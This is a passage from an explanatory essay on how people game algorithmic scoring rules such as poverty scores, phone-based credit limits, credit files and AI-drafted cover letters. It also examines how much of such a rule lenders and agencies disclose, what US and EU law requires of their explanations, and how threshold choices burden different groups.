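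The 15 per cent figure comes from a survey that didn't affect benefits, so it doesn't measure how much people lied in the census. It does mean that a scoring system can damage other data, including the surveys a government uses to estimate poverty. The lack of real change may also depend on the formula, which was secret and used 34 characteristics of a home and its contents. In the 18th and 19th centuries, England and Scotland taxed houses by their windows, which anyone could count. Owners boarded up windows in response, which made their homes darker but didn't make them any less wealthy.

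### A trial with the formula on the screen

Neither government told families exactly how to get a better score. A trial in Kenya came closer to giving people that information. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that set credit limits partly by how people use their phones, and more than a quarter of adults had such a loan at the time of the trial. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that imitated these lenders and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid cash rewards instead.

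The app recorded when people called, texted and used other apps, but not what they said or wrote. In some weeks it offered no incentive, to measure ordinary behaviour. In others it paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. These are some of the responses:

| Behaviour | Extra actions a week for each US cent paid per action |
|---|---|
| Sending texts | 24.5 |
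| Weekend calls with people outside the contact list | 1.2 |
| Different people called in working hours | 0.5 |

To turn these responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that each further change is harder than the last:

cost of *n* extra actions = ½ × *c* × *n*²

A person rewarded *r* per action gains most by taking *n* = *r*/*c* extra actions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list the cost estimates in the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the study's later title. In US cents, *c* is 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A reward of one cent per action should produce about 29 extra texts, two extra outgoing calls or 0.9 extra incoming calls. People can easily send texts on their own, but to receive a call they have to persuade someone to ring them.

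People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th. These differences harm a score more than the average amount of gaming does, because the lender can't tell a light texter who games the score from a heavy texter who doesn't.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use made them look like high earners, for example. Björkegren and colleagues compared ordinary prediction rules with rules that gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to change. They also randomly chose which people learned only the characteristic the app was trying to guess and which saw the formula in words (for instance, 5 shillings more for every ten calls made). Those who saw the formula could also move sliders to see how each change would affect their payment.

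In the 2020 results, showing people the formula reduced the predictive performance of ordinary rules by an average of 23 per cent, and that of adjusted rules by about 8 per cent. The 2026 appendix gives an example for the rule that predicted income, using the estimated model of people's behaviour instead of the actual payments. In this example, disclosure raises the ordinary rule's typical error from $3.57 to $3.88, and the adjusted rule's only from $3.58 to $3.59.

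A lender shouldn't apply these percentages to its own score. Even before anyone gamed them, twelve phone behaviours together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income. At sign-up, participants had discussed ways to change their behaviour, so they were better prepared than most applicants. They also had only a week to respond and little money at stake.

The trial could not have found improvement either, because Björkegren and colleagues deliberately left out behaviours that affect the target, and sending more texts doesn't raise anyone's income. Real digital lenders may reward more useful behaviour. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania cited by Björkegren and colleagues, a higher loan limit was among the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. Those savings may help with repayment if they last, as in the invented loan, but they won't if people just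 deposit borrowed money for a few days.

### Credit scores that people check, build or borrow

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 Americans who had student loans. FICO scores are credit scores that many American lenders use. The treatment was a quarterly email about logging on to the website of the lender Sallie Mae to view the score, as NBER's *Borrowers Aware of FICO Scores Are Less Likely to Be Over-due* (2019) describes. Borrowers assigned to receive the emails made fewer late payments and their scores rose, so the target improved along with the proxy.

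The higher scores alone would not have shown improvement, since opening a card can also raise a score. The result on late payments is more convincing because lenders want people to pay on time, and a borrower can't easily fake a payment to the company owed the money. But these borrowers already had loans, and the emails encouraged them to look at a score. People who have just been refused and receive a list of changes may react differently.

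Credit-builder loans are closer to what a recourse letter might recommend. In the usual version, the lender locks the money in an account, and the borrower receives it only after paying off the loan in instalments. The borrower ends up with some savings and a record of regular payments. Burke, Jamison and colleagues tested such a loan with a credit union in St. Louis in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*. The sample was 1,531 members who had expressed interest in one, according to *The Impact of a Credit-Building Loan Product and Credit Counseling*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.

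On average, the credit-builder loan did not raise credit scores. It also caused some members with existing loans to fall behind on them, apparently because they couldn't afford another monthly payment. A lender that recommends a credit-builder loan to everyone with a weak payment history could therefore make some of them less likely to repay.

Simply comparing people who took the loan with people who didn't would have missed this, because those who took it later improved their scores more. Suppose half the members would have gained 20 points anyway, the other half would have gained nothing, and only the first half took the loan. Borrowers would then gain 20 points more than the rest even if the loan had no effect. Burke and colleagues conclude that the loan attracted people whose scores were already likely to rise. Taking the loan can therefore be informative about a borrower even if the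 loan itself doesn't help. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that the loans made the score worse at predicting default in some cases.

Some people can get a payment history without making any payments. In the United States, a cardholder can add an *authorised user*, who may use the account but has no legal duty to pay the bill. The account's history can then appear in that person's credit file. Parents do this for their children, but companies have also arranged for strangers to join old, well-managed accounts for a fee. Avery, Brevoort and Canner, working at the Federal Reserve Board, examined this practice, known as piggybacking, in *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010).

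Ignoring all authorised-user accounts would remove the loophole, but it would also remove a legal protection. Federal equal-credit rules cover accounts shared with a spouse, so that someone who uses a joint family account can build a credit history from it. An entry in a credit file doesn't by itself show whether the cardholder is a husband, a mother or a stranger who charged a fee, so these records are a weak guide to how many people pay for the service. Like the invented applicant with a third card, someone who does pay is no better at repaying than before.

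### Cover letters after AI

A well-tailored cover letter used to take time to write, so employers could infer that an applicant who sent one had probably read the advertisement, wanted the job and could write. With language models, applicants can produce such letters with almost no effort, so many more can send them, including people with little interest in the job or little skill.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies an online freelance platform that introduced a tool for drafting applicants' cover letters. Applicants with access to the tool sent letters that matched the job advertisement more closely, and employers replied to them more often. But the tool also made the letters less useful to employers. After it arrived, a close match became a much weaker predictor of a reply, and employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories.

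Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that before language models were available, employers were willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they were not. They then simulated a market in which written applications no longer carry information about ability. In this market, employers hire the most able workers less often and the least able more often.

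The finding that those hired were less able comes from the model, while the change in employers' behaviour comes from records of real hiring. Both studies concern short freelance jobs, where employers may know little about an applicant beyond a profile and a letter. A hospital that interviews nurses and checks their licences would lose less information if letters stopped reflecting ability. Neither study is evidence that applicants became worse workers, because a letter can lose its value as a proxy while everyone's skill stays the same.

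### When people game and when they improve

| Case | Who changed the record | Cost of an empty change | What happened to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian poverty score | Mostly local officials | Very low once they had the formula | No reason to think poverty changed |
| Indonesian television question | Households | Almost nothing | Television ownership barely changed |
| Kenyan phone app | Participants | Low for texts, higher for incoming calls | The trial excluded changes to it |
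| Emails about credit scores | Borrowers | High, since a late payment is hard to disguise | Fewer late payments |
| Credit-builder loans | Borrowers, through a credit union | A monthly instalment | Worse repayment by some people with other loans |
| Borrowed card history | Cardholders, sometimes through a company | A fee or a favour | No direct effect on the user's ability to repay |
| AI-written cover letters | Applicants, with software | A few minutes | No evidence that skill changed |

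These cases differ in country, stakes and method, so the table is only a guide to what to look for. Gaming was most common where someone could change the record without changing what it was supposed to measure. For example, a clerk could alter an answer about income, or a family could deny owning a television. People improved where the record and the target were almost the same, as with paying a bill on time.

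The difficulty of gaming a measure matters mainly relative to the difficulty of meeting it honestly. The Indonesian families could have sold their televisions, but hiding them achieved the same result and let the families keep watching. Requiring a harder change doesn't guarantee improvement either. Credit-builder loans require monthly payments, which caused problems for some borrowers.

People can respond to a rule without knowing its exact formula. Indonesians reacted to a single question in a secret system, probably because they could guess that a flat-screen television made them look rich. Knowing the formula allows more precise gaming. Colombian officials could give a family a score just below the cutoff of 47, and Kenyan participants could work out which calls were worth making. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on which behaviours a rule rewards and who can act on it.

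Most theories of recourse assume that applicants act for themselves. In Colombia the main actors worked for the government, and piggybacking companies and letter-writing software can help many applicants at once. If each applicant has to discover a trick alone, a lender may have months before many of them use it, but an official or a company can repeat it thousands of times. In such cases, checks on the people who handle the data may work better than checks on applicants. In Colombia, the jump at 47 was somewhat smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers, though this link was weak and may have had other causes.

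### Testing the advice itself

None of these studies gave refused applicants a list of changes that would reverse the decision and then followed them to see whether they became better borrowers or workers. The sliders in the Kenyan study come closest, but its participants wanted a weekly bonus and had not been refused anything. Kanamori and colleagues and Fokkema and colleagues tested recourse software on records of people who had never received advice.

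A lender could fill part of this gap with its own trial. It would randomly send refused applicants either a letter giving only the reasons for the refusal or one that also recommends building up savings. It would need to record what people in both groups did, including whether they opened cards instead, and what it cost them. It should also count people who tried and failed, since a study of only successful reapplicants would leave them out.

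To compare repayment as well, the lender would have to offer loans to a small random sample from each group, whether or not they met the threshold, and accept some defaults.

Such a trial may need to be large. In the loan example, the lender would need repayment records for about 450 people who opened a third card. That would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, that they repay less often than the 500 established borrowers. If one in five people acts on a letter, the lender would have to send about 2,250 letters. The tipping point is 500 newcomers, so a lender that waits for repayment records may have almost reached that point before it discovers the problem.

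## Deciding how much of the rule to disclose

If a lender's letter recommends saving another month of living costs, applicants learn that the lender rewards savings. By comparing enough letters, they can work out much of the formula, including parts the lender would rather keep secret. Many organisations therefore reveal as little as they can, often arguing that people would otherwise game the system.

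### The case for secrecy

The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to decide which ones to audit. It keeps the formula secret and doesn't tell taxpayers their scores. According to Cofone and Strandburg's *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the reasoning is that if the agency published the traits that lead to an audit, people without those traits would know they could cheat safely. Police forces make much the same argument about surveillance equipment, as do credit bureaus about their scores and banks about fraud detection. Even when the discussion website Reddit made its code public, it withheld a part that protects its voting system from automated accounts.

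The argument holds even if applicants are honest. Once people know that an easy change raises their score, those who don't make it are at a disadvantage. Applicants then spend time and money on something useless, and the lender learns less from each score. When the lender refits its model, it may also refuse people who never gamed anything, like the 500 hypothetical borrowers who got their third card in the ordinary way.

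Automation can make this worse, because a trick that works on a formula works everywhere the organisation uses it, rather than on one interviewer's decision at a time. The formula also keeps awarding points for the trick until someone changes it, whereas an interviewer who notices that every candidate has started wearing a suit can stop giving credit for suits. The field evidence gives these worries some support, since Colombian poverty scores began to bunch below the threshold after officials received the formula. An organisation also can't take back a formula it has published.

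### When disclosure leads to gaming

Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure seriously increases the risk of harmful gaming only if four conditions hold together:

1. The proxy is only loosely tied to the target.
2. The disclosure concerns something applicants can change.
3. The change is worth its cost, including the cost of anything else they would have to change with it.
4. The change raises the score without making the person better qualified.

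The third credit card meets all four conditions. Age fails the second, and savings fail the fourth. A lender could therefore publish how it treats age and savings, and withhold only how it treats credit cards.

Applicants can't change some parts of a system, such as the outcome it predicts. Cofone and Strandburg use the example of a model that helps decide who gets parole. The parole board wants to know who will commit a violent crime, but the model predicts who will be rearrested for anything. Prisoners can't alter that choice, so publishing it creates little risk and lets others debate whether rearrest is a fair stand-in for violence. Some risk remains because the outcome can hint at the inputs. Patients who learned that a health score predicted spending might guess that extra appointments would raise their score.

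Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complexity makes gaming harder. When a model has hundreds of inputs, a change may help an applicant only in combination with several others, and few applicants could work out the combination. Recourse software weakens this argument because it can give applicants a flipset, which is a list of combinations that work. Cofone and Strandburg also expect few people to falsify records held by third parties, but in Colombia the officials who collected the answers appear to have changed them.

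Cofone and Strandburg also argue that many responses to disclosure are welcome. Someone who learns that late payments lower a credit score may start paying on time. They add a more controversial case, a prisoner who is likely to be rearrested for a drug offence but not for violence. If she hides her addiction, the model will wrongly predict that she won't be rearrested, and the board will rightly release her. By the causal definition she is gaming the score, because her risk of violence hasn't changed, yet the decision becomes more accurate, which they call *error correction*.

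An organisation that fears gaming can also choose a stronger proxy. Suppose a software company screens applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. It could keep this criterion secret, or switch to grades in software engineering courses and disclose the new criterion. Applicants can prove their grades with a transcript, and the easiest way to get good grades is usually to study.

### What the decision-maker may be hiding

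In their later paper *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) turn from the strategies of applicants to those of decision-makers. In economics, a *principal-agent problem* arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has its own interests and knows things the other can't easily check. Cofone and Strandburg treat public agencies as agents of the public, and extend this to private lenders, employers and landlords because laws against discrimination and unfair dealing give those firms duties to the public too.

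Such an agent can neglect its duties by buying a cheap, crude score, because most of the harm from its mistakes falls on the applicants it refuses. It may also concentrate on avoiding the mistakes that attract blame. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the newspapers may report it, but hardly anyone notices a defendant who was jailed unnecessarily. Similarly, a lender sees every default but never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

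Automation moves these choices to whoever designs or buys the system. Amazon built a tool to screen CVs and, according to Cofone and Strandburg, trained it on its own hiring history, which favoured men. The tool then disadvantaged women. Secrecy can protect a design like this from criticism, but an organisation is unlikely to admit that motive and more likely to cite gaming or trade secrets. New York City officials have cited both to defend withholding details of the process that assigns pupils to schools.

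Cofone and Strandburg find the usual defence of trade secrets weak when a public agency builds its own score or pays a supplier in advance to design one. The defence is that nobody would invest in a better score if rivals could copy it at once, but in these cases the public has already covered the cost. Secrecy can also last too long, because a score is usually much harder to reconstruct than a machine. A rival can buy a machine and take it apart, whereas the decisions a score produces are scattered among thousands of applicants.

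Cofone and Strandburg argue from incentives and don't measure how often organisations hide poor proxies. They accept that a secret, gameable proxy is sometimes the best available, when a sound proxy that people can't game would be too difficult or expensive to build. An organisation's claim that disclosure would lead to gaming can be true even when it is self-serving, so outsiders need a way to judge such claims without seeing the whole rule.

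### What error rates imply for disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with the *error profile*, the rates of each kind of mistake, overall and for each social group.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | Correct approval | False refusal |
| Unqualified | False approval | Correct refusal |

Gaming gets an unqualified person approved without making them qualified, while improvement makes them qualified first. Error correction gets approval for a qualified person who was wrongly refused. Knowing the error rates doesn't help anyone do any of these things, so an organisation can publish them safely.

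The next table applies their classes of proxy to 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants. The numbers are invented, and what counts as high or low quality depends on the decision.

| Proxy | False approvals | False refusals | Qualified share of those refused | What Cofone and Strandburg recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 3 | 4 | 4% | Usually publish the rule, with some protection for commercial investment |
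| Low quality | 45 | 45 | 45% | Publish almost everything |
| Moderate, balanced errors | 20 | 20 | 20% | Publish what people can't game, and show an overseer the rest if necessary |
| Moderate, mostly false refusals | 8 | 35 | 28% | Ask for a justification, and take fears of gaming more seriously |
| Moderate, mostly false approvals | 35 | 8 | 11% | Ask for a justification, and be suspicious of fears of gaming |

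Cofone and Strandburg argue that an accurate proxy is usually hard to game. A charity that wants committed staff could look for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, which few uncommitted people would do just to get a job. Ten hours in total would be easy to fake, but it would also predict commitment poorly. They allow for exceptions where a proxy is accurate but only accidentally linked to the trait it stands for. Being seen at a gang's hideout may identify its members perfectly until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves.

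Such exceptions may be more common than they suggest. The hypothetical company that predicted skill partly from published projects made no errors until applicants began to buy projects. Error rates measured before disclosure come from people who had no reason to game the rule. An auditor should therefore also search for the easiest change that raises the score without improving the target.

Keeping a low-quality rule secret protects little of value. Almost half of the people it refuses are qualified, so many of those who get around it are correcting an error. Such a rule can still be defensible as a first cut before a careful review, or where a better rule would cost more than the crude rule's mistakes.

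**Proxies of moderate quality** are the hardest cases, because they are loose enough to game and good enough to be worth protecting. The table suggests a reason to expect more gaming than error correction even when the two kinds of error are balanced, although Cofone and Strandburg see no general reason to expect this. The balanced rule refuses 100 people, of whom 80 are unqualified, so if everyone refused can make the same empty change, four out of five will be gaming. Error correction will be more common only if qualified people find the change much easier or are much more willing to make it.

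An imbalance between the two errors can be justified. Criminal courts are supposed to let many guilty people go rather than convict one innocent person, and wrongly denying food aid probably does more harm than wrongly granting it. The organisation should be able to give a reason of this kind. Cofone and Strandburg are particularly suspicious of an organisation that tolerates many false approvals and then argues for secrecy because gaming would cause false approvals.

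A rule's overall error rate can conceal differences between groups. In one example, a rule makes mistakes in 10 per cent of all cases, but in 3 per cent for group A and 35 per cent for group B. This is possible if group B makes up about 22 per cent of applicants. Two groups can also have the same overall error rate but opposite kinds of error. The reoffending tool COMPAS had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but its mistakes more often harmed Black defendants, by wrongly predicting that they would reoffend, and more often helped white defendants.

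Cofone and Strandburg argue that regulators should presume something is wrong in such cases and make the organisation explain. Publishing the full rule isn't always the remedy, because the favoured group may have more money and better advice for gaming it. They suggest publishing the parts that nobody can game and giving the details to an oversight body.

The value of an error profile depends on the outcome used to define an error. The health score trained on cost, for example, would have looked fair if its errors had been measured against cost. The organisation therefore has to say how it decided who was qualified. Many lenders also can't count their false refusals. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an organisation unable to estimate its errors has failed a minimum standard, and that it can still publish approval rates by group. Those rates can justify further questions, but they don't prove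 bias.

### Can openness make a score more accurate?

In theory, a public rule can be more accurate than one kept secret to prevent gaming. Cofone and Strandburg cite two results that support this. Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues (2021) compared secret rules with public rules designed to withstand gaming, and found that the public rules can be more accurate. Qiaochu Wang and colleagues (2022) found that publishing a model can improve its predictions even when gaming takes little effort.

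Disclosing the rule can help or hurt, as a version of the invented loan shows. Suppose 100 applicants have a 76 per cent chance of repaying and score 76, and another 100 have a 70 per cent chance and score 70. The lender wants to approve people with at least a 74 per cent chance. Each applicant can open one new card for €50, which adds 8 points to their score without changing their chance of repaying, but only people who know the rule think to do this.

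| Threshold | Rule is secret | Rule is public |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | No mistakes | 100 false approvals |
| 82 | 100 false refusals | No mistakes |

If the threshold is 74, publishing the rule lets the weaker group in with a score of 78. If the lender has already allowed for the card by setting the threshold at 82, publishing the rule lets the stronger group in with a score of 84, but the weaker group still falls short. Keeping the rule secret at 82 would lead the lender to refuse everyone, because it set the threshold expecting applicants to respond to the rule and they wouldn't know how.

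Of the two accurate combinations, the one with a public rule leads 100 good applicants to spend a total of €5,000 on useless cards. The one with a secret rule costs applicants nothing, but it is accurate only while the rule stays secret. If half of each group finds out, perhaps through a paid adviser, the threshold of 74 produces 50 false approvals and the threshold of 82 produces 50 false refusals. A lender should therefore choose its threshold and disclosure policy together, and estimate how many applicants already know the rule.

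Such results show that openness can help, but they don't show that it usually does. They depend on what people can change, how hard it is to change, and whether the organisation anticipates their response. In the Kenyan phone trial, disclosure did much less damage to rules that gave less weight to easily changed behaviour.

### Who chooses the reasons?

An ordinary refusal letter falls between secrecy and publication, since it gives only a few of the reasons for the decision. Barocas and colleagues point out that this gives the decision-maker a new power over the applicant, because the decision-maker has to choose which reasons to give.

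Lenders in the United States have room to choose how they identify the main reasons for refusing credit. The official commentary on the federal credit rules suggests two methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the threshold, or with the average among all applicants. Either way, it reports the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

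The invented applicant gets 10 points for two months of savings and 16 for having two cards. The two averages below are also invented.

| Compared with | Average points for savings | Average points for cards | Reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the threshold | 20 | 10 | Savings |
| All applicants | 10 | 20 | Number of cards |

Both letters are true and follow a suggested method, but they point the applicant towards different actions. Both methods identify the largest shortfalls rather than the easiest way to reverse the decision, and those shortfalls may include things the applicant can't change.

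The decision-maker can also choose which result its advice aims for, such as the interest rate on a loan. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could aim for the rate it thinks right for the borrower or the rate that earns it the most. Unlike explanation hacking, in which an organisation picks a flattering account of a past decision, this lets the organisation steer what the applicant does next.

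Giving people more options reduces this power but exposes the rule. Some companies offer simulators that show how a change would affect a score. Three entries would reveal every number in the invented formula. A person with no savings and no cards scores 44, one month of savings raises that to 49, and one card instead raises it to 52. A simulator that shows only "approved" or "refused" would reveal the formula more slowly. Barocas and colleagues expect firms that worry about gaming or copying to deny applicants this much freedom.

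At a minimum, they want organisations to disclose their method of generating explanations. They also suggest exploring a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act in another person's interests, like the one lawyers owe their clients. Such a duty could stop a lender from steering applicants towards its most profitable loan. It would be harder to apply to gaming, since opening a card might help the applicant get the loan but harm the lender.

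### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell refused applicants the specific, principal reasons, usually no more than four. Congress hoped that applicants would learn from these reasons how their credit fell short. But under the official commentary, as quoted by Barocas and colleagues, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A notice may list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The law therefore doesn't require lenders to provide a counterfactual explanation or workable advice.

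The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, applied these rules to machine learning in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It told lenders that they still had to give specific and accurate reasons, however complex the algorithm. In separate guidance, it said that lenders could not just tick a reason on its sample form if that reason didn't accurately describe why they had refused the person.

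The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not amend the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that uses a complex model must still state its reasons. Federal policy has been changing quickly, so anyone drafting notices should check the current regulation.

**EU data protection law.** In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman in Austria whose mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it gave her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

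The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people rights over fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, so an organisation could publish its entire source code and still fail this duty.

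In its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court says that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The Court is suggesting a counterfactual explanation, but it does not require one in every case, nor does it require workable advice. The explanation is meant to help people understand and contest the decision, so it is more useful for an appeal than for planning how to get a different result. Telling an applicant that the result would have been different at another address could satisfy the Court without giving the applicant any practical step to take.

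The ruling also limits trade secrecy. A firm that considers some of the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision. This right matters most where a person makes the final decision with a system's help, since data protection law already covers many fully automated decisions. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, the leasing industry association. Article 86 does not require the explanation to include a counterfactual or advice.

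It is debatable when Article 86 takes effect. The original date was 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, then postponed most requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and warns against assuming that every duty has been postponed. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to apply already. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1, and a lender could argue that the right to an explanation has no effect until those rules apply. It is safer for lenders to provide explanations now.

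| Law | Reasons | Counterfactual explanation | Workable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | Required | Not required | Not required |
| EU data protection law | Required for significant, fully automated decisions | Suggested by the Court where appropriate | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of the decision, and the system's part in it | Not required | Not required |

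### What to disclose, to whom and when

An organisation that meets all these duties may still leave an applicant with no idea what to do, so it has to decide how much further to go. Cofone and Strandburg recommend separating the kinds of information and the people who might use them. The invented lender could divide its information like this:

| Information | Who should get it | When |
|---|---|---|
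| What the score predicts, where the data came from and what the lender uses it for | Everyone | Before the lender starts using it |
| Error rates and approval rates by group, and how the lender calculated them | Everyone | Before use, and regularly afterwards |
| The applicant's own record and the main reasons for the refusal, including any they can't change | The applicant | With the refusal |
| How much to save, what else must stay the same and how long the advice holds | The applicant | With the refusal |
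| All the weights, including eight points per card, and every change that reverses a refusal | An independent auditor or regulator | Before use, and after each refit |
| More detail about a suspect part of the rule | The public, or an overseer if people could game it | When the lender can't justify its errors |

The applicant's letter doesn't mention the card, but it must not present savings as the only factor. If the number of cards was a main reason for the refusal, American law requires the lender to disclose it, even though the applicant may respond by opening one. Secrecy therefore can't fully protect a feature from gaming if that feature often decides who gets a loan.

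König and colleagues wanted people to be able to request an explanation listing everything a rule rewards, but that list would also show them how to game the rule. The auditor's copy partly resolves this conflict, because an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can examine the list without passing it on. In a lawsuit, a judge can restrict it to the lawyers and experts on each side.

These intermediaries may have interests of their own. A lender can choose and pay an auditor who asks few questions, and a government agency may be reluctant to criticise another part of government. Cofone and Strandburg advise looking at who funds an auditor, and suggest that unions or public-interest groups could act for applicants if bound by a duty of loyalty to them. An auditor also needs to understand both lending and machine learning, which few people do.

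Releasing information in stages lets an organisation adjust how much it discloses as it goes. The lender could start with the outcome, the data sources and the error rates, and reveal more if these raise questions it can't otherwise answer. It could also publish the weights of an old model once the new one no longer relies on them. Keeping the card weight secret only delays its discovery, because applicants can compare letters and advisers can test the rule with one client after another. The lender should use the delay to find a better measure than the number of cards.

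## Choosing a repair

A lender that finds out about the third credit card can raise its threshold, stop counting cards, check what applicants tell it or help them pay for something more useful. These repairs are enough only if the score predicts the right outcome. If it doesn't, as with the health score trained on cost, the organisation should first change what the score is trained to predict, because otherwise it will still choose the wrong people, even if the score is hard to game.

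### Raising the threshold

*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules when people can change their features in response to the rule. In the usual model, the decision-maker publishes a rule, and people change their features if approval is worth more to them than the money or effort required. The decision-maker anticipates these changes and picks the rule that will be most accurate once people have made them. If the changes are pure gaming, the standard answer is to raise the threshold, as when the lender moved from 74 to 82 to cancel the eight points from a new card.

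In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) examine who bears the cost of this accuracy. They define a rule's *social burden* as the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to win approval, whether or not they would choose to pay it. In the earlier example, 100 applicants score 76 and 100 score 70, and their scores are correct until they open €50 cards. About 76 of the first group and 70 of the second would repay.

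threshold 74: (76 × €0 + 70 × €50) / 146 = €24

threshold 82: (76 × €50 + 70 × €100) / 146 = €74

Milli and colleagues prove that if a rule is more accurate after people respond than the ordinary rule would be, it also has a higher social burden. The proof assumes that people's changes don't affect the outcome, and that a more promising record is always harder to reach. The invented loan doesn't meet the second assumption, because a card adds more points than a month of savings and is far easier to get. The trade-off between accuracy and social burden may therefore be less strict there, and a lender should look at other repairs before raising the threshold.

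Where the trade-off does hold, the sensible thresholds range from the ordinary one to the one most accurate after gaming. Milli and colleagues doubt that either extreme is usually right. An aid organisation responding to a disaster, for example, wants to spare people in need any extra hurdles, but supplies that go to people who gamed the rule can't go to anyone else. Raising the threshold in steps can also make sense, because people take time to learn a rule. Self-published romance authors, for instance, traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

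The full increase can also be too large if some of the changes are real improvements. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that, with a single feature, the most accurate threshold is then between the ordinary one and the one that would cancel pure gaming, inclusive. They assume that people who acquire a record do as well as people who already had it, so the result applies to savings but not to cards.

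### One threshold for people with unequal costs

Raising the threshold costs some groups more than others. If two groups have the same features but every change costs the second group 1.5 times as much, the second group's social burden is 1.5 times as high. With the figures above, raising the threshold would widen the gap between the groups from €12 to €37.

The burden can also differ between groups that face equal costs. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the threshold therefore adds more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. The study assumed a cost for each extra point rather than measuring it, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size in money.

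*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines the mistakes a single threshold makes when one group can game it more easily than another. Suppose one group can easily pay for courses that teach exam technique and the other can't. A threshold high enough to stop the first group's gaming shuts out qualified people in the second, and a threshold that is right for the second group lets in unqualified people from the first. In the model, any sensible single threshold lies between the two, so its mistakes always favour the group that already had the advantage.

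The size of the problem is easy to see in an example from Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*. Think of a public agency that offers a credit-building programme, which helps some people and harms others. It should admit everyone whose expected benefit is at least 0, but people can make their expected benefit look higher than it is, perhaps by becoming an authorised user on someone else's card. One group finds it worthwhile to shift its score by up to 0.90 and the other by up to 0.35. In Bong's model, this means that the same shift costs the second group about 6.6 times as much. For each group,

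effective cut-off = announced threshold − largest worthwhile shift

| Announced threshold | Effective cut-off, first group | Effective cut-off, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | −0.90 | −0.35 |
| 0.625 for everyone | −0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.90 for everyone | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 for the first group, 0.35 for the second | 0 | 0 |

The lowest single threshold that keeps out everyone the programme would harm is 0.90. It is correct for the first group, but it excludes people in the second group who would have gained between 0 and 0.55 from the programme. The midpoint, 0.625, minimises the larger of the two cut-off errors, but it admits some people the programme would harm.

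The threshold that does the most good overall also depends on group sizes. If applicants are spread equally densely around both effective cut-offs, it is the average of the two shifts, weighted by group size. When the first group makes up 80 per cent of applicants, this threshold is 0.79, and the second group in effect faces a cut-off of 0.44. A decision-maker who looks only at the total benefit will therefore do less for a disadvantaged group the smaller it is.

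Separate thresholds would solve the problem in theory, but Hu and colleagues point out that organisations can rarely apply different rules to people based on a protected characteristic. An organisation can sometimes reduce the difference in shifts instead by giving less weight to the feature that one group can change more easily.

### Dropping features that don't cause the target

If the lender stops counting cards, nobody gains by opening one, but the lender also loses useful information about people who opened them for ordinary reasons.

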